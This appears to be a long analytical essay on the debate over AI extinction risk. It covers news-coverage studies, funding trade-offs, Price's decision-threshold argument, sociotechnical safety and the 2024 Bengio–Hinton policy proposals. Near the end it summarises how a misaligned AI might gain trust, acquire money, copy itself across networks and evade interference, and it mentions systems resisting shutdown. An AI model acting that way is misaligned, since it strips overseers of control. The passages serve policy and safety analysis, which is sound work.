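One way to check whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is to look at news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes both warnings of 2023. The study used the language model GPT-4o to pick out 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to classify those effects. An article could fall into more than one category.

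Just over half the articles (50.6%) covered societal risks, chiefly the use of AI for political deception and economic harm such as job losses. Legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%, and their share was everywhere well below those of the other two categories. It was somewhat higher in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and among right-leaning outlets, at 9.1% compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones.

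On these figures, even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, the loss would have been only about one article in fourteen over the whole period. But the average could hide a few weeks around the extinction statement when the subject got far more coverage, and the study counts front-page articles the same as any others. The published shares also combine nearly three years of coverage, so they can't show whether stories about bias became rarer after May 2023.

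The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, so newspapers that charge their readers are probably underrepresented. GPT-4o also put 14.6% of 1,060 examples in a plainly wrong category when the researchers compared its labels with their own. Errors on that scale matter for a category as small as existential risk, though correcting them could hardly turn its 7% share into a majority.

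One present harm, environmental damage, did get less coverage than extinction. Mittelstadt and Wachter had listed it among the harms being overlooked, and it appeared in only 1.86% of the articles. Talk of extinction isn't an obvious cause, since jobs and elections got far more coverage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted news from six countries using a different list of risks. The largest category combined "socioeconomic and environmental" risks, so the environment may have contributed little to it. The researchers and the news database were the same in both studies, so the second result is only a partial check on the first.

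This evidence is hard to reconcile with the widespread impression that extinction dominated the news. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the published debate in Sweden, opens by observing that much media attention had gone to long-term risks and fears of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi likewise remark that alarmist coverage often follows existential themes. People may remember frightening headlines better than the many duller articles about copyright or recruitment software. The media version of the claim has little support as a description of overall coverage, but it could still be true of a few weeks in the spring of 2023. A month-by-month count of articles would settle that.

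### Research money

Surveys and newspaper counts don't measure what institutions do. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of recent research, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) say that the distraction claim "remains contested". They think Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. They contrast it with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review is mainly about people treating AI systems as human and has only a paragraph on distraction, but it is right to separate individuals from institutions, because a few officials or donors can redirect an institution without any change in public opinion.

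A trade-off between work on extinction and work on present harms seems most likely in funding, because a grant can be spent only once. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of one of the main arguments for existential risk, mentions that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on the subject. That donation took money from work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have funded such work, for example research on discrimination, rather than buying shares or paying for malaria nets.

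Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organizations, and steady or growing Google searches for AI ethics and related harms, as signs that talk of extinction has not diverted money or attention from these concerns. Their evidence dates from 2023, when the warnings were only months old and funders may have been acting on much earlier decisions. Funding may also have continued but grown more slowly. They also give a plausible example of a real conflict. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice and abuse from training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does nothing about the most important danger. A laboratory with a fixed safety budget could not fully satisfy both.

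The two groups, however, are unlikely to be each other's main competitors for money. The $600 million is about 2% of the $25.2 billion that went into generative AI in 2023. Brauner and Chan want companies to spend less on making AI smarter and more on making it safe and studying its effects on society, which would let both kinds of research grow. The claim about money is plausible in particular cases but unproven in general, because nobody in this debate has traced grants from one field to the other.

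### Lawmakers and the Distraction Argument

Swoboda and colleagues have tested the claim most systematically as it applies to politics. They set it out as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from addressing present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

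The claim about investment failed on the second question, since ChatGPT explains the boom better. It is also weak on the third, because some of the extra money could pay for work on present problems. They agree that company heads are prominent in policy debates but attribute this to the power and money those executives already had. They accept that executives who resist regulation and promise to police themselves could distract from present harms, but they regard this as ordinary corporate behaviour. They also think that evidence of larger dangers strengthens the case for regulating now.

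Their evidence on how companies frame the discussion is weak. They point out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But a company has to respond to a scandal, so its response doesn't show what it prefers to discuss at other times. They also cite whistleblowers who alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, and infer that the company wanted less talk about every kind of harm. This doesn't follow, because a company can keep its employees quiet about its own failings while its chief executive publicly discusses superintelligence.

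The evidence on legislation is better. President Biden's executive order on AI came months after the extinction statement and still dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He objected that it could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialized models, which might be just as disruptive. California's outcome is roughly the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. But the veto is weaker evidence than Swoboda and colleagues suggest, because the legislature had already passed the bill and could have spent that time on something else.

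Reports by state committees on AI also suggest that talk of extinction has not distracted lawmakers from present harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares these reports with research papers on human–computer interaction and related subjects. Of the committee reports, 44% discussed misinformation and 27% discussed excessive reliance on AI in decisions. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that 48% of the research papers discussed. The paper treats such counts as only a rough measure of attention, and a committee's brief may have limited what it could cover. Still, if talk of extinction had distracted these lawmakers, at least one of their reports should have discussed that risk.

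The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is the best example for those who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the summit emphasized existential risk, but argue that international meetings naturally take up global problems, just as climate summits discuss warming and not local air pollution. The comparison is only partly apt, because misinformation also crosses borders and the same few companies sell their products everywhere. An international meeting therefore had good reason to discuss present harms as well. A government can put only limited diplomatic effort into AI at any one time, and Britain put most of its effort at this meeting into the more distant danger.

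Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum and that concern about one danger of a technology can spread to others. They concede that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction, in principle and in practice. That concession matters because most critics' case never depended on lawmakers forgetting present harms entirely. The American record through 2024 doesn't support the claim that talk of extinction displaced those harms from legislation. Particular summits, hearings and bills probably did use up time that officials would otherwise have given to present harms, but nobody has measured how much.

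## How much evidence is needed to dismiss a catastrophic risk

*Nature*'s editors wanted people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, but they never argued that one was improbable. Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly replied that nobody should dismiss a danger of that size without very good evidence that it is remote, and that the editors had none. Their argument doesn't depend on who profits from the warnings or whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

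### From preprint to journal article

In a preprint dated 22 July 2023, Price and Connelly complained that critics in the editorial and a similar *Washington Post* article assumed, "absurdly", that people can't worry about two things at the same time. They were more troubled by what they saw as a serious error of judgement about risk by a journal as influential as *Nature*. On 3 October, *Nature* published their letter of disagreement, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (Price and Connelly, 2023), on page 31 of volume 622.

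Price then reworked the preprint on his own, with Connelly's permission, and *Royal Society Open Science* published it as *Big Bang, Low Bar* in May 2024. A draft from October 2023 has no separate section on objections. In the final version, Price thanks two anonymous referees for their comments and adds a short section answering two objections.

Both men had an interest in the dispute. Price had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he co-founded, and Connelly was its director when they wrote the preprint. Such a centre stands to lose money and reputation if a leading journal persuades scientists that its subject is fearmongering. They disclosed these posts in a footnote, and their argument doesn't depend on readers trusting them.

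Price had already used the rule in a 2019 article about cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can happen near room temperature, which most physicists have rejected since 1989. The article reappears in Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*. In the cold fusion case, the possible loss was a missed source of clean energy, but he already considered catastrophic risks the more important use of the rule.

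### The argument in six steps

Price takes the moral basis of the rule from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argued in 2007 that people who make decisions under uncertainty must consider what happens if they are wrong. Emergency rooms give ECGs and blood tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain, because a patient with a failing heart could die if sent home. Criminal courts, which may be just as unsure, acquit some guilty people because they are more worried about convicting innocent ones. Douglas concluded that society shouldn't excuse scientists from this duty, since everyone else has to meet it.

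The rest of the argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone who makes a public judgement under uncertainty is responsible for considering the consequences of error.
2. The worse it would be to dismiss a danger wrongly, the more improbable the danger must be before anyone may dismiss it.
3. If AI does threaten humanity's existence, dismissing the danger wrongly could cost eight billion lives.
4. So nobody may dismiss it without good evidence that its probability is extremely low.
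5. Many leading AI scientists take the danger seriously, and *Nature*'s editors had no comparable body of expertise on the other side.
6. So the editors should not have dismissed it.

Price criticizes the editors' conduct, calling their dismissiveness "little short of reckless". None of the six steps in his argument is a claim that AI will probably kill anyone, and he insists that he isn't taking a side on that question. Dismissing the risk could be reckless even if AI never kills anyone, just as a driver who speeds past a school is reckless even if no child steps into the road.

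The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fifth is shakier, because Price admits that there are major figures on both sides. He gives the sceptics' expertise less weight because of step 2. He doubts that they have allowed for the chance that they are mistaken and are still sure enough to dismiss the risk. Sceptics may find this unfair, but Price answers that anyone who complains about the asymmetry hasn't understood risk management.

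He argues that a magazine's opinion page should carry the duties of a safety committee because no institution had yet taken responsibility for judging the risks of AI, which left the duty to whoever could influence the discussion. He singled out *Nature* partly because of its reach and partly because he preferred criticizing an institution to criticizing named people.

### Putting a number on the bar

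Price states his rule only in words. A formula that people use to decide whether to act on a weather forecast makes it exact. Suppose that a precaution costs *c* whether or not the disaster comes, and that it prevents a loss *L* if the disaster does come. Without the precaution, the expected loss is the probability of disaster multiplied by its size, *pL*. The precaution is worth its cost when *pL* is larger than *c*, so the threshold is

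*p* = *c*/*L*

Here *c* is the cost of taking a risk seriously, and *L* is the loss from ignoring it if it turns out to be real. Price's rule is that the threshold falls when *L* grows and *c* stays the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, which makes *L* $8 quadrillion, and that a research programme on extinction risk would cost $10 billion. Dividing the cost by *L* gives a threshold of 1 in 800,000. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand should therefore pay for the programme. Refusing to pay requires confidence that the chance is below 1 in 800,000, and finding extinction far-fetched isn't enough to establish that.

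The formula assumes that the precaution always works, but no AI research programme is guaranteed to. If the precaution removes only a fraction *e* of the risk, the threshold rises to *c*/(*eL*). The table shows how much the threshold depends on *e* and on what "taking the risk seriously" means. Its inputs are made up, and the results are calculated from them.

| Response | Cost | Threshold if it removes all the risk | Threshold if it removes 1% of the risk |
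|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | $10 billion | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Long halt to frontier AI | $10 trillion | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8 |

The research and the halt require different amounts of evidence, so a person could consistently support the first and oppose the second. Most of the disagreement about what governments should do concerns policies between the two.

The decision *Nature*'s editors faced, whether to answer the case for extinction risk or dismiss it, was much smaller than either. Answering it might have cost $10,000 in staff time. An editorial does very little to prevent extinction, so suppose a more careful one would have removed only a millionth of the risk. The threshold is again 1 in 800,000. With numbers like these, Price is right that the editors owed the scientists an argument. But the extinction statement asked for the danger to become a global priority, and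 the same reasoning supports that request much less strongly because it would cost so much more.

### The shuttle and the airliner

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the elastic seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rockets' supplier, Thiokol, had warned his managers six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that the flight should wait. Thiokol's managers agreed at first. Then one NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, another asked whether they wanted him to launch "next April", and the managers overruled their engineers.

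NASA's management told the commission investigating the Challenger accident that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. In an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that the engineers he surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. With a launch every day, NASA would lose a shuttle about every 270 years at the managers' figure and about every three months at the engineers' figure.

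Price concludes that institutions should listen to their experts, especially when the message is unwelcome. He concedes that the comparison with AI is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the system whose failure they predicted, and the launch was the next morning, whereas artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that equal or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks, was not that close. He doesn't mention two other differences that weaken the comparison. The engineers could point to a particular part, a known weakness and a weather forecast, while the extinction statement described no mechanism. NASA also had an easy precaution that would have worked, which was to wait for a warmer day.

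Price then suggests commercial aviation as a safety standard for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and an assumed three serious accidents a year, the rate is roughly one accident per ten million flights. He offers this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the risk that people should accept from AI that threatens the species.

Price's comparison with aviation is cruder than he admits, because the aviation figure is a risk per flight and AI has no obvious equivalent. A risk of one in ten million per year would add up to about 1 in 100,000 over a century, but if the same risk applied to each new model, the total would depend on how many models companies build. Price also treats the level of risk that people should accept as though it were also the threshold for taking a risk seriously. An airliner that nobody could show to meet the aviation standard would stay on the ground. Nobody can show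 that frontier AI meets that standard either, so the comparison, read strictly, would halt the whole industry. Price wants a research community that works on both short-term and long-term risks, and he does not recommend a halt.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Taken literally, the rule would require a level of safety that no inventor could demonstrate for any new technology. Suppose a flight carrying 150 people has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing them all. The expected loss is 0.000015 lives. With eight billion lives at stake, keeping the expected loss that low would require the chance of extinction to be below about two in a quadrillion.

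Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises him an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the mugger is to be telling the truth, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet seem like a good bet. Someone who warns of a catastrophe can likewise make an improbable warning seem worth acting on by naming a large enough loss.

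Counting future people makes the problem worse. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize an influential school of thought about existential risk for relying on such sums. They cite a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity stays on Earth and a high one of 10^58 happy simulated beings if it spreads through space. With even the lower figure in the illustrative table, a $10 trillion halt would be worthwhile at a one in a billion chance of extinction, if the halt worked. Cremer and Kemp think that decisions based on such expected values are hard to justify and fall short of best practice in fields such as disaster risk reduction. Price's argument doesn't depend on counting future people, because he counts only the people alive now and mentions the biosphere in passing.

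He calls Pascal's mugging "a reasonable point" but answers that any practical response will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which would rule out the mugger. He adds that the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

For the second answer, Price cites a 2021 survey of people who worked on long-term AI risk, who are among the people least likely to think it negligible. But he could have made the point with more sceptical forecasters. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, have put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at roughly 0.4%, or 1 in 250. That exceeds three of the four thresholds in the table and is far above the mugger's one in a trillion. So Price does escape the objection in the case of AI, but only by making his slogan apply to fewer risks than it seemed to.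 If a risk must reach some minimum probability before the rule applies, then even an enormous catastrophe doesn't count below that minimum, and he never says what it is.

Price's first answer also has a weakness. If the people raising an alarm also certify that it is credible, any group can qualify as experts by studying a catastrophe for long enough. Price can fairly reply that Stuart Russell, whom he names as a leading voice of concern, made his reputation in AI itself. That is a good reason to listen to Russell, but it doesn't give a general way to tell experts from enthusiasts.

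### What it costs to listen

Price's slogan "big bang, low bar" refers only to how much is at stake. When he wrote about cold fusion, he described the cases that worried him more carefully, as ones with "a high cost for false negatives, with a low cost for false positives". The slogan leaves out the second condition, which is the *c* in the formula.

Cold fusion fits the fuller description well. According to an article that Price quotes, Google spent $10 million investigating it from 2015 and found no evidence of the original effect. That is a small price for checking a possible source of unlimited clean energy. Whether AI fits depends on the proposed response, since a few research grants would cost little but a long halt would cost a great deal.

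Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, stress that attention is limited. The attention given to a risk therefore counts toward *c*. Including it raises the threshold but doesn't remove it, so the objection is a reason to do the calculation properly rather than to ignore the danger.

Price and Connelly reply that the two kinds of risk are connected. If algorithms that addict people to their devices are harming mental health, they write, people will find it harder to deal with every other threat. In his later article Price accepts that time and money are finite and that "choices need to be made". He thinks a joined-up approach would avoid wasteful specialization. He also says that his rule has implications for how to divide resources, but he doesn't work them out. It is not obvious how he could, because the rule covers every catastrophe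 that isn't extremely improbable and provides no way to rank them.

The emergency room example is more instructive than Price acknowledges. An emergency room can tolerate many false alarms because an ECG and a blood test sort most of them out within hours, and it doesn't operate on everyone with chest pain. There is no comparable test for extinction by AI, so a false alarm could use up money and attention for decades. Cold fusion shows how long such a question can stay open. In 2021, more than thirty years after the first claims, a US government energy agency held a workshop on it and acknowledged that there was still no widely accepted experiment that researchers could repeat on demand.

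Each failed search should lower the probability, eventually below the threshold, but Price doesn't say when to stop looking. In a 2015 essay, he asked whether science could listen to its mavericks "without opening the floodgates", and answered, "I'm not sure". His article on AI doesn't return to the question.

Price also doesn't discuss the possibility that the response to a warning might itself do catastrophic harm, which Cremer and Kemp call "response risk". They welcome academic work on extinction, but they fear that the field as it stands could recommend measures that leave humanity worse off, and they say there are many historical precedents. *Nature*'s editors had little evidence for their worry that doomsday talk fuels an arms race. But a war fought with AI weapons would be catastrophic, so by Price's own standard it isn't enough to say that the idea is unproven. Someone who accepts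 a low bar of evidence for taking catastrophic risks seriously has to apply it to the dangers of raising the alarm as well as to the dangers of ignoring it.

### Probabilities that nobody can measure

Price rejects the objection that the sums are worthless because nobody can measure the chance of something that has never happened. The difference from NASA's case is one of degree, Price argues, since NASA had no large statistical trials to draw on either. People who manage risks often have to work with imprecise, disputed figures based on experts' qualitative judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice and has consequences.

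This answer is good as far as it goes. A journal that refuses to estimate the probability but tells people to stop worrying is in effect treating it as very low. If the probability is unknown, nobody can say it is below 1 in 800,000.

Bareis and colleagues complain instead that numbers make guesses look like science. They found calculations of probabilities, thresholds and dates throughout the 81 papers, and think these lend authority to whoever produces them. They also found that almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as investment, politics, and access to chips and data. They would rather use those conditions to judge how plausible a scenario is. A probability estimate does deserve less weight if whoever made it didn't consider whether the chips will exist.

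However, doubts about precision affect some decisions much more than others. The managers' and engineers' figures for the shuttle differed by a factor of a thousand, even though engineers could test its parts. If estimates for AI are just as unreliable, a risk put at 1% could be as low as 1 in 100,000. The research programme in the table is worth its cost across that entire range if it removes all the risk, but not if it removes only 1% of it. If the halt works completely, it is worth its cost at the top of the range, but its cost far exceeds its benefit at the bottom. People who can't measure the probability can still act sensibly when a precaution is cheap and likely to help, but they have much less to go on when it is expensive or may not work.

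### Predicting extinction by a date

Price asks a great deal of people who dismiss the danger but says almost nothing about people who are sure of it. Bareis and colleagues quote one such person from the academic literature, the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI "will lead to the permanent disempowerment" of humanity by 2100 at the latest, for instance through extinction. They also quote a critic, David Thorstad, who says the idea that AI will improve itself until it surpasses people as far as people surpass mice is an extraordinary claim that requires "correspondingly extraordinary evidence". He points to obstacles such as the slowing improvement of computer hardware.

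In his writing on cold fusion, Price had already addressed Thorstad's principle, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous. He agreed that people should be very cautious about surprising claims until there is a lot of evidence for them, but denied that this justifies ignoring the evidence or refusing to consider that it might exist.

That is a sound defence of saying that AI *might* destroy humanity, but not of saying that it *will*. Large stakes make a small probability worth acting on, but they don't raise it, so a forecaster who moves from 1% to 90% needs evidence for the increase. Overestimating the risk can also do harm. A government that was certain of extinction by 2100 would have reason to accept almost any sacrifice to prevent it, including a halt to AI development costing trillions of dollars or a war over another country's data centres.

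This objection applies to some of the people on the side that *Nature*'s editors attacked, but not to the extinction statement, which gave no date or probability, so it doesn't justify the editors' position. Price tells readers to be sceptical of overly dismissive experts and asks whether those experts have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. He doesn't ask the same of Dung or anyone else who is confident of disaster.

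## Science and the question of who defines AI safety

Huw Price wanted editors to listen to the experts who were raising the alarm about AI. In July 2023, *Science* had already published a guest editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), about which experts should be heard. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The editorial gives their views, not the journal's.

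### The case against a purely technical agenda

Technical research on AI safety tries to make a model do what its developers intend, for instance by testing it for dangerous abilities or working out how it reaches its answers. By mid-2023 this research was attracting a lot of money. Lazar and Nelson wrote in their editorial's abstract that major AI companies were "purportedly" investing heavily in it while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The British government had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning its AI safety summit. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that "only a sociotechnical approach" could truly limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

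Sociotechnical safety treats AI risk as a product of AI systems together with the institutions and people around them. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes it as placing the risks of a technical system in the context of the broader systems to which it belongs. A sociotechnical study of a hiring program would cover the software, the company that uses it, the managers who can overrule it and the law that lets rejected applicants complain. Lazar and Nelson justify this wider view in a passage of the editorial quoted by Albergotti (2024) in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. They cite years of research showing that, where nobody restrains them, people use digital technologies to gain money and power at the expense of rights, justice and democracy. They conclude that any effort to make advanced AI safe must also protect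 all three.

The criticisms in the abstract imply that companies shouldn't treat research on future systems as a substitute for the teams that handle present harms, and that governments shouldn't spend their new safety money on technical work alone, though the abstract doesn't list these demands separately. Both concern priorities and budgets, and a government could meet the demand on it without passing a law.

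The word "only" could mean that technical work isn't enough by itself, which is hard to dispute. It could also mean that technical work matters less than reforming institutions, but that claim is much weaker, because reforming regulators and review boards doesn't show an engineer how to stop a model from pursuing the wrong goal. Lazar seems to have meant the first. He co-organized a meeting at Stanford in November 2023, and *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports his view that the best hope was to combine "deep technical work" with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

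The idea already had support on both sides. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called AI systems sociotechnical and described an emerging consensus among researchers on fairness and researchers on existential risk that technical methods have fundamental limits in formalizing values such as safety. Safety engineers had reached a similar view by another route. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, draws on system safety, a discipline that has dealt with dangerous software-controlled systems for decades. Its practitioners regard safety as a property of a whole system, including the model, the interface, the operators and the organization that employs them, so in their view a reliable model doesn't guarantee a safe system.

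### An accurate program that does harm

Suppose a benefits agency buys a program to detect fraud. The agency handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The program catches 900 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 honest claims, or 990 families. Its engineers can truthfully report that it classifies 98.9% of claims correctly.

Whether it is safe depends on what the agency does next. If a caseworker checks each flagged claim before anyone's money stops, the 990 families may never notice. But if the agency has dismissed its caseworkers, stops payments automatically and takes six months to hear an appeal, the same program leaves 990 honest families without an income. An engineer who halved the false alarms would still leave 495 families in that position, whereas a rule that payments continue until somebody has checked would protect nearly all of them without changing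 a line of the model. Tests of the model alone would not reveal the difference. (The Dutch tax authority's risk profiles did their damage in roughly this way.)

The agency can also make things worse while its own figures improve. Suppose it judges the program only by the amount of fraud caught and adjusts it to flag more claims. The program now catches 950 frauds, 50 more than before. It also wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, so the agency accuses 4,950 innocent families, 3,960 more than before.

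A theorem by the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell generalizes this point. In Valenzuela and Harding's explanation, a person cares about several independent things, but a system optimizes a measure that covers only some of them. Under mild assumptions, enough optimization will make the outcome arbitrarily bad by that person's real standards, because the system improves its measure by using up the things left out of it. At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied the idea to the concerns of several people instead of one. Anyone whose concerns the designers leave out then ends up worse off than before, rather than only missing a share of the benefits. He used an argument originally made for taking technical AI safety seriously to argue for letting more people take part.

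Workshop participants questioned how well the theorem fits real systems, where the things people care about are often linked. For example, if every wrongly accused family appealed and each appeal cost the agency money, the agency would have some financial reason to avoid false accusations.

The "purely technical approach" is partly a caricature, since a good engineer might also ask about the appeals process. But Dobbe points out that the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, written by 96 experts, concentrated on technical ways of reducing risk even though it recognized the need for system safety. The report also admitted that technical assessments often miss hazards because tests differ from the real world.

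Sociotechnical methods have a weakness too. Shalaleh Rismani told the workshop about a technique that begins with the losses people want to avoid and then looks for failures of control that could cause them. It assumes that people have some control over the system and already know which losses matter. It therefore suits a benefits agency well but is much less suited to an AI system that might escape human control, the danger that worried many of the people who signed the extinction statement.

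### How the two editorials differ

The two editorials appeared within about three weeks of each other and both complained about who was setting the agenda, so their arguments are easy to confuse.

| Question | *Nature*, June 2023 | Lazar and Nelson, *Science*, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger of extinction real? | Offers no estimate, but leaves extinction out of the "actual" risks | The abstract takes no position, but accepts that advanced AI has "potential dangers" |
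| Who has too much influence? | Company executives and technologists | Those who define safety as a technical problem |
| What is missing? | Researchers who study AI's harms, and communities that suffer them | Knowledge of how technology interacts with society |
| What should happen to discussion of future dangers? | People should stop talking about doomsday | Researchers should study future dangers together with present ones, in a broader way |

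On the second and third questions the two largely agree, and nothing in their agreement depends on the probability of extinction.

The disagreement is in the last row. *Nature*'s editors wanted attention moved away from one kind of danger, so their case depended on extinction being improbable, which they never argued. Lazar and Nelson asked for a different way of studying all the dangers, so their argument holds whether the risk is large or tiny. Theirs is the better argument, but a minister with £100 million to spend would learn from it that engineers alone shouldn't plan the research, not how to divide the money between biased software and systems that might resist being switched off.

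Some researchers have tried to involve more people in writing the rules for AI systems. Valenzuela and Harding report that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The rules that won enough support differed significantly from those Anthropic's staff had written. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's, and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. Google DeepMind held focus groups with women and members of three ethnic minorities in the United States, and these groups also produced rules that differed from the developers'.

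So wider participation is possible and needn't make a model worse. But workshop participants doubted that a private company should run democratic exercises, and they worried that keeping only widely supported rules would favour majorities. Many also thought that adjusting a finished model comes too late. Neither project let the public decide whether the company should build the model, which is a large part of what "on whose terms" ordinarily means.

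### A dispute over the word "safety"

By 2024 the argument had become partly about vocabulary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI catastrophe for more than a decade, told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" needs a different name from having banks use AI to make fair loans. He guessed that researchers on bias were broadening the word "safety" to destroy efforts to prevent extinction. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, objected more mildly, saying people should specify which danger they mean.

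Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, sided with them. He compared AI safety with the American agency that protects workers from injury, and asked readers to imagine that agency also having to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He also feared that mixing physical dangers with disputes over diversity would expose both to partisan attack.

This is a good argument for giving different jobs to different offices, but it doesn't show that the problems have different causes. What went wrong at the benefits agency (pressure to save money, nobody checking, a target that leaves out what matters) could easily happen at a laboratory with a dangerous model. Yudkowsky's guess about motives has the same weakness as *Nature*'s remarks about technology firms. Even if he were right about some researchers, their motives wouldn't show whether the broad definition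 is a good one.

Nelson replied that the broad meaning was the original one. She said academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always used it, and the British government was narrowing the word to technical problems of future systems. Albergotti gives the opposite history, in which a small group worried about catastrophe had used the term for most of the previous decade, while people working on bias thought of themselves as a separate field. Nelson can cite the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in support, but she led that work, so she was defending her own usage, as Yudkowsky was defending his. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) explains that the Blueprint followed conventional safety science in putting discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems.

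People fight over the term "AI safety" because money and official mandates come with it. The new American AI Safety Institute's remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workers' skills. Aguirre guessed in March 2024 that "safety" was near its widest use and that people would soon turn to other words. Within about fifteen months, Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

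### What Bengio, Hinton and others asked for in 2024

*Science* gave more space to extreme risks the following spring. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in the journal on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors included Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Jan Brauner, who had helped to write the extinction statement. *Science*'s publisher labelled the article a Policy Forum in its press release, which is reproduced in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*

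The article explains how disaster might happen, which the extinction statement did not. Companies are building systems that pursue goals on their own. The reward used to train such a system usually fails to capture everything its developers want, so the system may learn to satisfy the literal instruction without doing what they intended. A capable system with the wrong goal could then win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across computer networks and exploit weaknesses in other software to avoid interference. This could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". Bengio and colleagues say society must take this possibility seriously, but they don't estimate its probability.

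They also describe how people could lose control of AI without it rebelling. If AI is faster and cheaper than human workers, companies, governments and armies may have to let it make important decisions, and check those decisions less, or lose to competitors that do. Each system could work as designed while people gradually lost the ability to intervene. This is a sociotechnical danger in Lazar and Nelson's sense, described by some of the world's best-known computer scientists.

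Their requests were much more specific than anything in the two editorials:

- Major technology companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Developers of frontier AI should have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits.
- Regulators should require outside auditors to have deep access to models from the start of development, and should protect whistleblowers.
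- Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it if worrying abilities appear.
- Until regulations are complete, companies should publish the precautions they will take if a model acquires particular dangerous abilities.

Spending a third of the AI research budget on safety would be a very large increase, given the article's estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. The press release on Scimex made the proposal sound even larger because it referred to a third of "their budgets" without specifying AI research.

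Safety cases reverse the usual burden of proof, under which regulators have to show that a product is dangerous. The developer would have to show that the model is acceptably safe, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do, because tests of AI models can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out. Bengio and colleagues justify acting early by saying that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. This is Price's rule about the consequences of error, and it supports the research and the audits much more strongly than it supports a halt. Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this difference by proposing requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain abilities and relax if progress slows.

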